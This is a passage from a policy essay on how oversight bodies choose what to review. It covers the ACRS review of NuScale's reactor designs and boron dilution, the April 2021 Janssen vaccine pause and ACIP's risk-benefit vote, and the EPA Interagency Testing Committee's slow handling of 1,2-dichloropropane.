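
Tier 1 items could also end without a requirement. The NRC had merged the question of filters with the Tier 1 work on vents. The ACRS favoured an approach based on reducing radioactive releases, which it called a "needed defense-in-depth measure" (quoted in a reply from the NRC staff). In August 2015 the commissioners ended the rulemaking that covered filters, concluding that filters would bring no substantial safety benefit once plants had the improved vents and could add water. The NRC also left guidelines for managing severe accidents, another part of Tier 1, to voluntary industry efforts.

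Being placed in Tier 3 did not by itself determine what happened to an item, but it could put the item at a disadvantage. The Commission had found the emergency strategies and the original vents necessary for adequate protection of the public, so their cost did not matter. Later proposals, including hydrogen control, had to be substantial improvements that justified their cost.

The staff also assessed those proposals after the Tier 1 measures had reduced the risk. Suppose a plant has 8 units of risk, two fixes would each halve the remaining risk, and the regulator requires a fix only if it removes at least 3 units. The first fix the staff consider removes 4 and passes. The second then removes only 2 and fails. The order in which the staff consider the fixes therefore determines which one the regulator requires.

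The order of work can determine which protection a plant ends up with, and the staff chose that order partly by who was available. For measures that deal with the same accident, such as vents and hydrogen controls, the NRC could have reduced this effect by comparing them side by side before requiring either. Starting with vents was still sensible, because they also help operators cool the core. It is also not a mistake to count only the risk that remains.

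## NuScale and the committee's own workload, 2016 to 2026

The ACRS also has to ration its own time. One of its largest recent reviews covered a small reactor designed by NuScale Power, an Oregon company. By Bowen and colleagues' count, the committee discussed NuScale at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 reports.

At the end of 2016 NuScale applied for a design certification, which approves a standard design that other companies can then build. The design put up to 12 reactor modules, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity, in one large pool. It had no pumps to push water through the core. Hot water rose from the core through a channel called the riser, cooled as it passed the steam generators, and sank back to the bottom of the core through the downcomer, the gap around the riser. In an accident, emergency valves would open without electrical power. Steam would then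 leave the reactor vessel, condense on the cold wall of the containment vessel around it, and flow back to the core as water.

### From chapters to focus areas

The committee began in the usual way. The staff's safety evaluation had 21 chapters on subjects such as electric power and radiation protection, and the committee reviewed the drafts a few chapters at a time in 2018 and 2019. It then changed its method for the final draft. One member read each chapter closely and advised the others on whether to discuss it. The committee spent most of its remaining meetings on five topics that cut across chapters, as it explained in the ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020):

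- the emergency cooling valves
- the coiled-tube steam generators
- boron dilution and other ways the chain reaction could restart
- the radioactive material an accident could release
- the probabilistic risk assessment

Boron dilution is a good example of why the committee did this. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep a shut-down reactor from restarting. When the water boils, the boron stays behind and the steam condenses into almost pure water, some of which collects in the downcomer. If something then pushes this water into the core, the chain reaction could restart fast enough to damage the fuel.

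Suppose, with invented numbers, that condensation replaces the downcomer's water at a rate of one fifth per hour and that the water mixes evenly. After t hours, the boron concentration has fallen from C₀ to C₀e^(−0.2t), so it halves in about three and a half hours. The committee also reported that in some accidents the downcomer can lose too much boron in a few hours.

No single chapter covered the whole problem, so someone had to trace the water from the start of the accident until the reactor was safe. The accident chapter left out how operators would refill the reactor, the risk chapter left out boron dilution, and a later applicant was to write the detailed procedures.

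The committee's members had already spent about a year on the chapters when they proposed the focus areas, and they still read every chapter of the final draft. Their experience therefore doesn't show that a committee can skip the chapters.

### The committee's doubts in 2020

On 1 June 2020 the committee wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the boron issue was resolved (ACRS's *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020)). It also doubted NuScale's risk figures. NuScale had calculated a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year for each module, more than 300,000 times lower than the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, but the calculation left out boron dilution. If dilution damaged a core once in ten million module-years (another invented figure), the design would still easily meet the benchmark, but its core damage frequency would be over 300 times NuScale's figure.

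The staff's reply to the committee's refusal was a single sentence saying that they acknowledged its viewpoint (NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020)).

NuScale was already changing the design by adding holes in the riser to keep boron in the downcomer and changing the settings that open the emergency valves. These changes worked until the valves opened and the water level fell below the new holes. Operators trying to refill the reactor might push diluted water into the core, and they had no way to measure where the boron was.

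In its final report of 29 July, the committee nevertheless found reasonable assurance that the design was safe, and it supported certification. It asked to review the recovery strategy later, along with an updated risk assessment and further tests of the valves. The staff thought these events would not damage the core and saw no need to add them to the risk assessment, but the committee did not completely agree. An NRC employee who dissented from the staff's position wrote that core damage was the most likely result and that the design needed more changes (NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*).

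In October, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, by committee member March-Leuba (2020), described three ways diluted water might reach the core. In one, operators add water until it spills over the top of the riser. This restarts natural circulation, which sweeps unmixed water from around the steam generators into the core. March-Leuba noted that the staff had relied on two research papers they had not presented to the committee in detail. He accepted that the analysis could wait until engineers had designed the rest of the plant, but wanted it finished before the NRC issued a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. In November the committee told the staff that it disagreed with three of their answers on boron and would return to the issue when someone applied for a licence to use the design (ACRS, 2020).

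The postponement was safe in the short term, because certification does not allow anyone to run a reactor, and it had a clear end point. Its weakness was that the committee and the staff expected a later applicant to solve the problem with operating procedures. If no procedure worked, the remaining option was to change equipment that the NRC had already certified. The design changes explain only part of the committee's shift between June and July, since nobody had yet settled what would happen after the valves opened.

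### Legal finality and the excluded items

The NRC published the certification in January 2023, and it took effect on 21 February (NRC, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, 2023). A certification is a regulation, and this one became an appendix to the NRC's licensing rules (American Nuclear Society, *Final rule certifying NuScale SMR design published*). An NRC spokesman told the Associated Press that nobody could legally challenge the design when a company later applied to build it (McDermott, *1st Small Modular Nuclear Reactor Certified For Use In US*, 2023), a protection lawyers call finality.

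The staff proposed to withhold finality from three parts of the design: a shield wall, the system for monitoring combustible gas after an accident, and the strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes. The committee supported certification on that condition. A later applicant has to supply the missing design work or evidence for an excluded item, and opponents can still contest that item. The certification therefore gives the applicant less certainty, but one part does not have to delay the whole design.

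Some committee members wanted a delay anyway. They thought NuScale should finish its work on unstable flow inside the steam generator tubes, which could wear the tubes out, before it received any approval.

The rule's exclusions did not include boron dilution. The committee could still examine it at the licence stage, when the procedures and the new risk assessment were due. But an opponent who blamed the equipment instead of the procedures would probably have been told that the NRC had already settled the design. In its letter, the committee kept the question on its own agenda, but only an exclusion in the rule could have clearly preserved everyone else's right to raise it.

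### The design changes accepted in 2025

The issue of boron dilution came up again with a new design before anyone had to test this. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of the US460, a larger version with up to six 77-megawatt modules. This time it asked for a standard design approval, which the staff grant without making a regulation.

ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor*, a letter of 21 May 2025, gives the committee's view of how NuScale dealt with the older issues.

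| Issue | Position in 2020 | Outcome in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boron dilution | Committee wanted a recovery strategy before a plant was licensed | More holes and slots in the riser; baskets of boron that dissolve into the recirculating water |
| Steam generator tubes | No finality | A limit on time spent in unstable flow, with tube inspections |
| Combustible gas monitoring | No finality | A passive device that removes oxygen, so monitoring is unnecessary |
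| Emergency valves | More tests needed | Tests completed and concern resolved |

NuScale solved the boron problem with equipment rather than the operating procedures that everyone had expected in 2020. It designed the US460 to cool itself for 72 hours without any action by operators. NuScale's calculations showed only a small margin before the chain reaction could restart, but they included several cautious assumptions, and the staff's own simulations of the flow also found enough mixing. The committee accepted this evidence, asked NuScale to work out how cautious the assumptions were, and said that each new load of fuel should have enough margin.

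The staff issued the approval that month, two months ahead of schedule (NRC's *NuScale US460*).

The committee reviewed only what had changed since the first design. It held 70 percent fewer meetings with NuScale and the staff, and wrote one letter instead of 28. Much of that reduction must have come from its earlier work on the first design, so a completely new reactor would take longer to review.

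### What the reviews cost in time and money

In their 2026 study for Columbia University, Bowen and colleagues estimated how much time the committee adds to licensing. Using NRC records of applications since 2000, they measured the time between the staff's advanced safety evaluation and the committee's report. They compared this with the total time between when the NRC accepted an application and when it made a decision.

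| Type of approval | Number | Committee's review | Share of total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined licences | 8 | 2.5 months of 85, on average | 2.9% |
| Early site permits | 6 | 2.4 months of 45, on average | 5.3% |
| Construction permits | 2 | 3.1 months for Hermes, 1.4 for Hermes 2 | 12.7% and 9.8% |

On these figures, a combined licence would still have taken about 82 months without the committee's review. Hermes 2 was also faster overall, taking 10.2 months from acceptance to the final safety evaluation, compared with 18.4 months for Hermes.

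The method misses some of the work. Subcommittees often meet before the staff finish their advanced evaluation, and nobody publishes how long the staff and applicants spend preparing. If the committee recommends a change, the staff may also need more time to respond. For Grand Gulf, the only early site permit where this happened, the committee's estimated share is 16 to 24 percent. The range of 3 to 11 percent excludes NuScale's 40 meetings because no share was calculated for design certifications. The upper end of that range comes from two permits for one company.

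The committee cost between $5.4 million and $6.3 million in each of the four fiscal years the authors examined, or roughly $183,000 to $245,000 per report. In 2023, $836,000 of this went to members' pay, and most of the rest went to permanent staff. The authors think the unpublished cost of preparing for the committee could equal or exceed the committee's own budget.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, two days after the committee's US460 letter, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. It required the agency to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. According to the NRC's page about the committee, reviews were to focus on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. Bowen and colleagues give the phrase as "truly novel and noteworthy" and point out that the order does not specify who decides what qualifies.

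The committee now treats reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards as its minimum duties. As recently as March 2025, it reported on a second extension of the licence for the Virgil C. Summer plant (NRC, *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports*, 2025). After the order, the NRC exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from its rule that the committee must review licence renewals. The committee had reviewed all 89 renewals the NRC had approved by July 2025. Bowen and colleagues agree that most renewals no longer need its attention, but they think the NRC should change the rule instead of repeatedly exempting itself from it.

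The committee still reviews old plants. In September 2025 it reported on a chemical reaction in the concrete at the Seabrook plant and on the restart of Palisades in Michigan, according to the NRC's list of the committee's letters. Palisades had closed in 2022, and no American nuclear plant had ever restarted after closing. Michigan residents phoned in to the committee's public meeting to raise concerns. The committee found the restart plan sound, advised the staff on cracks in the steam generator tubes, and promised to follow the plant's early operation.

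### Who should choose what the committee reviews?

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, wants the committee to limit its reviews to new technologies that matter for safety, meet firm deadlines, and avoid reviewing approved designs again (*Accelerating NRC Reform*, 2025). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance and Idaho National Laboratory want Congress to drop the requirement that the committee review every application. Bowen and colleagues, who summarize these proposals, read the alliance's and the laboratory's as letting the NRC decide whether the committee reviews an application. The laboratory's version would also, perhaps by accident, remove the duty to publish the committee's reports on applications. Congress created that duty after the dispute over Fermi.

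Bowen and colleagues would let the committee decline a review only if the committee itself makes the final decision. The commissioners have less technical expertise and would probably rely on the staff, who might prefer that nobody examine their work. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric's atomic business, made the same argument to Congress in 1962.

The paper's other reason is political pressure. Trump had dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without cause, and other commissioners told Congress they worried about further dismissals. An administration official had also reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. The NRC's chairman, David Wright, confirmed the remark and said he had pushed back. If Congress removed the committee's duty to review new reactors while the order still held it to its legal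 minimum, that minimum could include no licence reviews.

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that the fifth copy of a reactor needs less review than the first. Bowen and colleagues have the better argument about who should decide what the committee reviews, because the staff should not decide whether their own work is checked. The committee's record suggests it would give up work it doesn't need, though some might worry that it wouldn't. After eight licence renewals under its older procedure, it dropped one round of meetings and cut the time it required of applicants and staff by two-thirds. A harder problem is that the commissioners appoint the committee's members, so giving it the final decision would protect its independence only if the appointments were independent too.

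### Is novelty a good stand-in for risk?

Thermal shock showed that a familiar design can develop an urgent problem. Novelty is also an unreliable guide to severity, as two problems with the first NuScale design illustrate.

If one control rod stuck and the core became cold enough, the reactor could restart even without boron dilution. This was unusual enough that NuScale needed an exemption from one of the NRC's basic design criteria. But the restart would take a day or more, reach at most 2 percent of full power, and leave the fuel undamaged. Most of the committee accepted the exemption. The US460 did not need one.

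Boron dilution was potentially far more serious, but engineers had known about it for years. March-Leuba cited a survey from 2000 of the problem in ordinary pressurized water reactors. NuScale's passive cooling could separate the water from the boron in a new way. A reviewer looking only for unfamiliar parts would have picked the emergency valves and could easily have missed boron dilution.

Ranking by calculated risk would not have found it either, because NuScale's risk assessment had left it out. Such omissions are more likely in a new design, which has no operating experience to reveal them, so novelty is a good reason to check whether a risk assessment is complete. For older plants, cracks and other evidence from operation are a better guide than novelty.

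The committee's method for the US460 is a reasonable compromise. One member read each chapter and wrote a memo on whether the full committee should look further. This takes far less time than a series of meetings, and someone on the committee still reads even the familiar chapters before the others decide not to review them further.

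## The Janssen vaccine pause of April 2021

Reactor reviewers often waited years for the evidence they needed. Evidence about a new vaccine's rare harms comes much faster because it can be given to millions of people within weeks, but some of that evidence comes from people the vaccine has injured. In early 2021, US agencies sorted the same open question about the Janssen vaccine twice in two months.

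On 4 February 2021 Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for emergency authorisation of its single-dose COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA decides whether a vaccine may be used in the United States, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get it. Each agency has its own advisory committee on vaccines; the CDC's is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP).

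### Fifteen clotting events against ten

Janssen's main trial had 43,783 participants, about half given the vaccine and half a placebo. *Janssen Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine for the Prevention of COVID-19* (2021), an FDA briefing paper for the agency's committee, gives the number of clotting events in each group.

| Event | Vaccine (21,895 people) | Placebo (21,888 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clots in deep veins, mostly in the legs | 6 | 2 |
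| Clots in the lungs | 4 | 1 |
| Strokes and related events | 4 | 3 |
| Heart attacks | 1 | 3 |
| Clotted haemorrhoids | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The totals are weak evidence of an effect. If the vaccine had none, 15 or more of the 25 events would still fall in the vaccine group about one time in five. Clots in the deep veins and lungs look more suspicious, at ten against three. That would happen by chance about one time in 20, but comparing enough subgroups will turn up a difference like this even if the vaccine has no effect.

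In one notable case, a healthy 25-year-old man had a seizure 19 days after vaccination, and doctors found a clot in one of the large veins, called sinuses, that drain the brain. They removed it, but by the next day there was another. The case led to a pause in the trial. The investigator at first thought the vaccine was responsible, but later agreed with Janssen that it was not. A recent infection and unusual anatomy may have contributed.

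The FDA's reviewers were less sure. Many of the people with clots already had risk factors, but the reviewers could not rule out the vaccine as a cause because of the timing and the imbalance between the groups. They called the data insufficient to determine the cause and recommended surveillance as more people were vaccinated. Janssen would have to report serious events within 15 days and send monthly safety reports. It also planned to study insurance claims and health records.

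The benefits were much clearer. The vaccine prevented about two-thirds of moderate to severe COVID-19, and the seven people in the trial who died of the disease had all received the placebo. On 26 February the committee voted 21 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA's *Summary Minutes 164th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021) records that members discussed a second dose, new variants and protection for older people, but does not mention clots. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day.

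### Why the trial could not settle it

By late April the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of a rare clotting disorder in 7.98 million doses, or 1.9 per million. At that rate, the number of cases to expect among the trial's vaccinated participants is:

21,895 × 1.9 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.04

A trial of this size therefore had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one case. For a 95 percent chance, it would need enough people to expect about 3 cases, or roughly 1.6 million vaccinated people. By the same rule, a trial with 21,895 vaccinated people and no cases can only show that the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 21,895, or 137 per million. The same limit applies to any test for rare failures, including tests of AI models.

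The trial happened to include a case anyway. The 25-year-old man with the clot also had a low count of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. This combination turned out to be the important clue, but the briefing paper's account of his case does not mention the low platelet count. The CDC later estimated that clots in the brain's sinuses with low platelets normally affect about one person in a million. If that is an annual rate, the chance of a case occurring by coincidence in the vaccine group during about two months of follow-up was roughly 1 in 300.

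That looks damning only in hindsight. In February nobody had connected this condition with vaccines, and the trial could have turned up any of hundreds of others that were equally rare.

Follow-up study was the right choice for this question, because studying it beforehand would have required an enormous trial and delayed an effective vaccine during a pandemic. The briefing paper did not set a number of cases that would prompt a pause, although a number would have been hard to set for a disorder that nobody had yet described.

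### Spontaneous reports and linked records

A safety signal is a pattern in the data that suggests a possible new harm and needs checking. US agencies look for signals in two main kinds of data.

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects spontaneous reports, which anyone can file. It covers the whole country, so it can pick up very rare events quickly. But many events go unreported, and a report does not show that the vaccine caused the event.

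The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the health records of more than 12 million people a year. With them, the CDC can count cases among vaccinated people without waiting for reports, and can compare the rate with what it would normally expect. Its weakness is its size. By 17 April it covered about 142,000 Janssen doses and contained no cases of the disorder. At a rate of 1.9 cases per million doses, the expected number was 0.27, so even if the danger was real, the Datalink would have contained no cases about three times in four.

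The Datalink covered 5.2 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which use a different technology called mRNA. If these vaccines had caused clots in the brain's sinuses with low platelets as often as Janssen's did, about eight cases should have appeared, but the CDC confirmed none. Finding no cases was good evidence about these two vaccines but almost no evidence about Janssen's.

### Six cases and no vote

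The signal came from spontaneous reports of blood clots with low platelets. By 12 April there were six such cases after 6.86 million Janssen doses, all in women aged 18 to 48, and none after more than 180 million doses of the mRNA vaccines. European regulators had already linked the same condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which, like Janssen's, uses a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells.

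Doctors now call the disorder thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS). They think the patient's immune system makes antibodies against a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate more platelets, which form clots. This leaves too few platelets in the blood, so a patient can have clots and dangerous bleeding at the same time. Heparin, a standard treatment for clots, may make the disorder worse.

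On 13 April the CDC and FDA recommended a pause and sent doctors an alert about the disorder and its treatment. ACIP held an emergency meeting the next day but did not vote. According to CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021), which records a second meeting on 23 April, members had wanted to know the risk by age and sex, and how benefits compared with risks in each group. Six cases were too few to show this. The pause continued as an interim measure.

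### What ten days of case-finding added

FDA physicians read incoming reports every day, and the agencies requested medical records and consulted haematologists. By 21 April they had confirmed 15 cases. Twelve of the patients had clots in the brain's sinuses, so the count under the original definition had doubled. The other three were included because the agencies had widened the definition to cover clots elsewhere in the body.

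All 15 were women, and the rate was highest among those in their thirties.

| Women's age | Cases | Doses | Cases per million doses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 3 | 579,709 | 5.2 |
| 30–39 | 7 | 594,215 | 11.8 |
| 40–49 | 3 | 692,370 | 4.3 |
| 50–64 | 2 | 1,367,529 | 1.5 |
| 65 and over | 0 | 757,710 | 0 |

These rates depend on very few cases, and ten more possible cases were still under review. Men had received almost 4 million doses without a confirmed case since authorisation, but the trial had already shown that a man could get the disorder.

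Three of the women had died and seven were still in hospital. Their medical histories were not a reliable guide to who was at risk, but their symptoms began 6 to 15 days after vaccination, whereas the ordinary headache after a vaccine usually starts the next day. The typical patient went to hospital five days after her first symptoms, so a warning could get people treated sooner.

### The vote of 23 April

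*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) contains the comparison that ACIP had asked for, which estimates the effects over one month of a million doses in people who would otherwise be unvaccinated.

| Per million doses | Women 18–49 | Women 50 and over | Men 18–49 | Men 50 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 | 272 | 2,821 |
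| Intensive care admissions prevented | 56 | 661 | 51 | 760 |
| Deaths prevented | 6 | 394 | 6 | 471 |
| TTS cases expected | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The CDC's record of the meeting has higher figures for the younger women, with 13 cases against 657 hospital admissions, but a similar balance between them.)

The Janssen vaccine's benefits clearly outweighed its risk for people over 50. For younger women, the balance depended on whether they could get another vaccine. Three of the 15 TTS patients had died. At that rate, seven cases per million would mean one or two deaths, against six prevented. If a woman could get an mRNA vaccine within two weeks, Janssen's benefit would fall by roughly half, to about three deaths prevented per million. If she could get one the same day, there would be little reason to choose Janssen's. Dr Sanchez, a committee member, made a similar point, saying that the country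 had other vaccines with no known cases of TTS.

The CDC also modelled the effects on the whole population over six months, assuming that people could still get mRNA vaccines. It estimated that resuming Janssen vaccinations for all adults, at half the earlier pace, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths, with 26 expected cases of TTS. Resuming them only for people over 50 would prevent between 54 and 257 deaths, with two expected cases.

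ACIP's working group considered four options:

- recommend against the vaccine for everyone,
- recommend it for all adults, with an FDA warning,
- recommend it only for people aged 50 and over, or
- recommend it for all adults, while telling women under 50 about the higher risk and that they could choose another vaccine.

An age limit would have made some clinics stock two vaccines. Health departments also relied on the single-dose vaccine for people who might not return for a second dose, such as those who were homeless or in prison.

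The committee voted 10 to 4, with one member recused, to recommend the vaccine for all adults. The FDA added a warning that the clots occurred mainly in women aged 18 to 49. MacNeil and colleagues report that the four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to these women. They had a good case, because the committee could have pointed younger women towards the alternatives while keeping the vaccine available to everyone, including women who could not easily get another one.

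### Did the pause do more harm than good?

Several members of the public told ACIP that the pause had damaged confidence in vaccines. Surveys showed that it had damaged confidence in at least the Janssen vaccine. The share of people willing to take it fell from 49 percent before the pause to 19 percent on 19 April.

The evidence on people's willingness to take other vaccines was mixed. In one poll, 40 percent of people said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier. In another survey, about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to take any brand. None of these surveys can separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the news about clots, which would have come out anyway.

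The delay also did harm. If a million people, divided equally among the four groups in the CDC's table, had waited ten extra days and got no other vaccine, the CDC's monthly figures imply about 70 more deaths. Even if none of them ever took Janssen's vaccine, they would have avoided only about two cases of TTS. The actual harm from the delay was lower, because many people could get an mRNA vaccine instead.

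Supporters said the pause gave doctors time to learn about the disorder. Six of the patients had received heparin, all before the alert. (None of the three who died had received it, so heparin does not explain those deaths.) But the agencies could have sent the alert without stopping vaccinations. Tom Shimabukuro of the CDC told the committee that his staff would have investigated the cases with or without a pause, though he thought the pause might have helped them work faster.

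A stop of a few days was reasonable while nobody knew whether six cases were the first of many. Extending the pause for older people is harder to defend. On 14 April, all the known cases since authorisation were in women under 50, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to people over 50. ACIP could have supported resuming vaccination for older people at once while it waited for better figures on younger women, although clinics would have had to manage two sets of rules temporarily.

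### From a warning to a restriction

The agencies continued to review TTS cases after the warning was added. In December 2021 ACIP voted unanimously to recommend the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. On 5 May 2022 the FDA restricted Janssen's vaccine to adults who could not get another COVID-19 vaccine, could not take one for medical reasons, or would otherwise stay unvaccinated. By then the agencies had confirmed 60 cases of TTS, or about 3.2 per million doses, and nine of them were fatal. The FDA ended the authorisation in June 2023 at Janssen's request.

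The reported rate was higher than the 1.9 per million of April 2021, but still very low. Alternatives were also much easier to get by 2022, so the same rare risk was harder to justify. Regulators may need to revisit a safety decision even when the danger has barely changed.

The trial's broader question about ordinary clots took longer. In October 2021 FDA staff still described it as a "potential emerging safety concern", with 2,792 reports that nobody had yet checked in detail. Ordinary clots are harder to investigate because they are common. About one person in 1,000 has a clot in a deep vein or lung each year, so around 900 of any 8 million people would have one within six weeks even without a vaccine. A few hundred extra cases could easily go unnoticed among these, while six cases of TTS stood out. For common conditions, linked records and trials are therefore more useful than spontaneous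 reports.

Monitoring led the FDA to revise another of its February judgments. The trial had one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in each group, and the FDA considered a link to the vaccine unlikely. In July 2021 it added a warning about the syndrome.

### When regulators can demand more evidence

Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007, lets the FDA require safety studies for licensed vaccines and approved prescription drugs. A study must be meant to assess a known serious risk, assess signals of a serious risk, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest is possible. If the product is already approved, the FDA also needs new safety information before it can add a requirement.

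Before the FDA can require a company to study a safety question, it must find that reports of side effects and its own surveillance of health records would not be enough to answer it. It can require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not answer the question. The company must provide a timetable and report on its progress, and the FDA can fine it for missing deadlines without good cause.

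Janssen's vaccine never received a full US licence, so this section did not apply to it. Janssen's duties came from the conditions of the vaccine's emergency authorisation, which the FDA could change or revoke.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a standing procedure for new signals. Its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, normally takes up a signal after a designated reviewer has confirmed that it deserves analysis. The committee ranks signals by the severity of the harm, the strength of the evidence, the number of people exposed, and whether a precaution could protect them. Urgent signals can skip the normal timetable. The committee then chooses among several steps:

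- If there is at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine causes the harm, it usually recommends a change to the label.
- If the evidence is too thin, it asks the company for more data or a new study, or waits for the company's next regular safety report.
- If the harm could change the balance of benefits and risks, it can call for a full review, which may end with the medicine restricted or withdrawn.

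It can also recommend a label change and ask for more data at the same time.

The EMA's committee reviewed eight American cases of TTS and found them very similar to those after AstraZeneca's vaccine. On 20 April 2021, three days before ACIP's vote, the EMA announced that the label should carry a warning and that the benefits still outweighed the risks. Its decision was easier than ACIP's because each European country decided for itself who should get the vaccine. That autumn, the committee also recommended listing ordinary vein clots on the label as a rare side effect, while the FDA was still evaluating them.

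### The US committees since 2025

ACIP could act within ten days partly because its working groups were already reviewing vaccine data every week. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 voting members and began appointing new ones. He said the committee had too many conflicts of interest and that replacing every member would restore public trust. That summer the CDC also removed representatives of major medical societies from the working groups.

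The FDA has at times bypassed its own committee. In February 2025 it cancelled the committee's annual flu vaccine meeting, due in March, and then chose the strains without the committee's advice.

ACIP already had rules for conflicts of interest, which are a fair concern. In April 2021 the member who worked on trials of COVID-19 vaccines declared that work at the start of the meeting and did not vote. Replacing every member at once removed people who knew the surveillance systems and their weaknesses, which would make it harder to interpret a handful of unusual cases within a few days.

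## Chemicals that need testing: the US Interagency Testing Committee and its successors

Regulators in the 1970s had almost no safety data on most industrial chemicals, whereas the vaccine committees had reports of injuries within weeks. More than 55,000 chemicals were on the American market when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976. The Act made companies responsible for producing safety data and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require tests.

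EPA could not require tests on 55,000 chemicals at once, so the Act also created a committee to choose which ones to test first, based on their need for study.

### Fifty chemicals, twelve months

The Interagency Testing Committee is made up of government officials rather than outside experts. Its eight original members came from EPA, the Departments of Labor and Commerce, the National Cancer Institute and four other federal bodies. The law now provides for ten members and limits their conflicts of interest. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, they must consider:

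- how much of a chemical companies make, and how much is likely to escape,
- how many workers and members of the public it reaches, and for how long,
- whether related chemicals are known to be harmful,
- what information exists, and whether testing would add to it, and
- whether laboratories have the capacity to do the tests.

The committee could designate up to 50 chemicals for priority action. EPA then had 12 months to begin writing a rule requiring tests, or to explain in the Federal Register why it would not. The committee could also recommend a chemical without designating it, in which case the 12-month deadline did not apply.

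Even at 50 chemicals a year, EPA would have needed 1,100 years to get through 55,000. But EPA believed that only a small percentage were harmful, and the committee's task was to find likely candidates early. It first met in February 1977, two months ahead of schedule, and recommended ten chemicals or groups of chemicals that October.

### One solvent, 1978 to 2026

On 30 October 1978, the committee designated 1,2-dichloropropane, a solvent used in paint and furniture-finish removers. It wanted tests for cancer, gene mutations, birth defects, nerve damage and harm to wildlife. A survey from the early 1970s had estimated that about 700,000 workers were exposed to the chemical.

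The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed the case in GAO's *EPA's Reviews of Chemicals* (1991).

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee designates the chemical | 30 October 1978 | |
| EPA proposes a test rule | 6 January 1984 | 5 years 2 months |
| EPA issues the final rule | 9 September 1986 | 2 years 8 months |
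| EPA receives the last test results | May 1989 | 2 years 8 months |

EPA's proposal was more than four years late. The chemical's only American manufacturer then argued that tests were unnecessary because few people were exposed, and said that companies had marketed just 3 million pounds of it in 1982. EPA answered that production capacity was between 41 million and 144 million pounds. Both figures could have been right, since one was for sales and the other for capacity.

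The tests found adverse effects in rats. EPA judged the environmental tests unacceptable. By June 1991 it had sent the results to two bodies concerned with workers' health and had written to the manufacturer and users, but had not restricted the chemical.

According to EPA's *Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloropropane*, the agency named the solvent a high priority in December 2019 and released a draft evaluation in September 2026, nearly 48 years after the committee's designation. In the draft, EPA finds that 14 of the 15 uses it examined contribute significantly to an unreasonable risk to health. Eleven of these uses affect workers, and the other three are consumer uses, as a cleaner, polish or wax. EPA (2026) says that products made in the United States have not contained the chemical since 2022, but that imports still might.

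The findings are preliminary, and the danger has probably changed a lot since 1978. The trade magazine PCI reports that the uses in paint strippers and furniture-finish removers largely disappeared decades ago. But if the draft is right, some workers faced an unreasonable risk for decades after the committee asked the right question.

### A deadline for starting

EPA usually missed the deadline at first. By 1980 the committee had recommended 38 chemicals or groups of chemicals, and GAO's *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out Its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980) found that EPA had let the 12 months pass without acting on 33 of them. EPA may not have acted on the other five either, because some recommendations were less than a year old and so not yet due.

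EPA was short of scientists and had to write test standards before it could require any tests. It also read about 95 percent of everything published on a chemical, going back as far as 50 years. For one group of dyes, this took about 400 literature searches and produced some 35,000 references. One EPA director thought reviewing only the last 10 to 15 years of research would find most of what mattered at half the cost. Other officials worried that a company would challenge a rule by citing a study EPA had not read.

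In May 1979, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA over the missed deadlines, and a federal court in New York ordered the agency to submit a plan for complying. EPA proposed to publish an "advance notice" of each rule instead of a proposed rule, and hoped the notice would count as starting the rulemaking. Its draft schedule allowed at least 18 months for the notice and usually more than five years for the final rule.

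EPA's timing later improved. The committee nominated biphenyl, which is used to make dyes, on 25 May 1982, and EPA proposed a test rule on 23 May 1983, two days before the deadline. But EPA did not issue the final rule until September 1986, and it did not settle the study plans and reporting dates until June 1987. The law set a deadline only for starting the process, so EPA could meet it and still take years to get any data.

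GAO's 1991 figures for 16 chemicals show the same pattern. EPA took an average of 3.9 years to get from nomination to a test rule, or to an agreement or decision that replaced one. Only three of the chemicals took about a year. Companies then took 2.1 years to deliver results, and EPA took another 2.1 years to review them.

### What happened to the results

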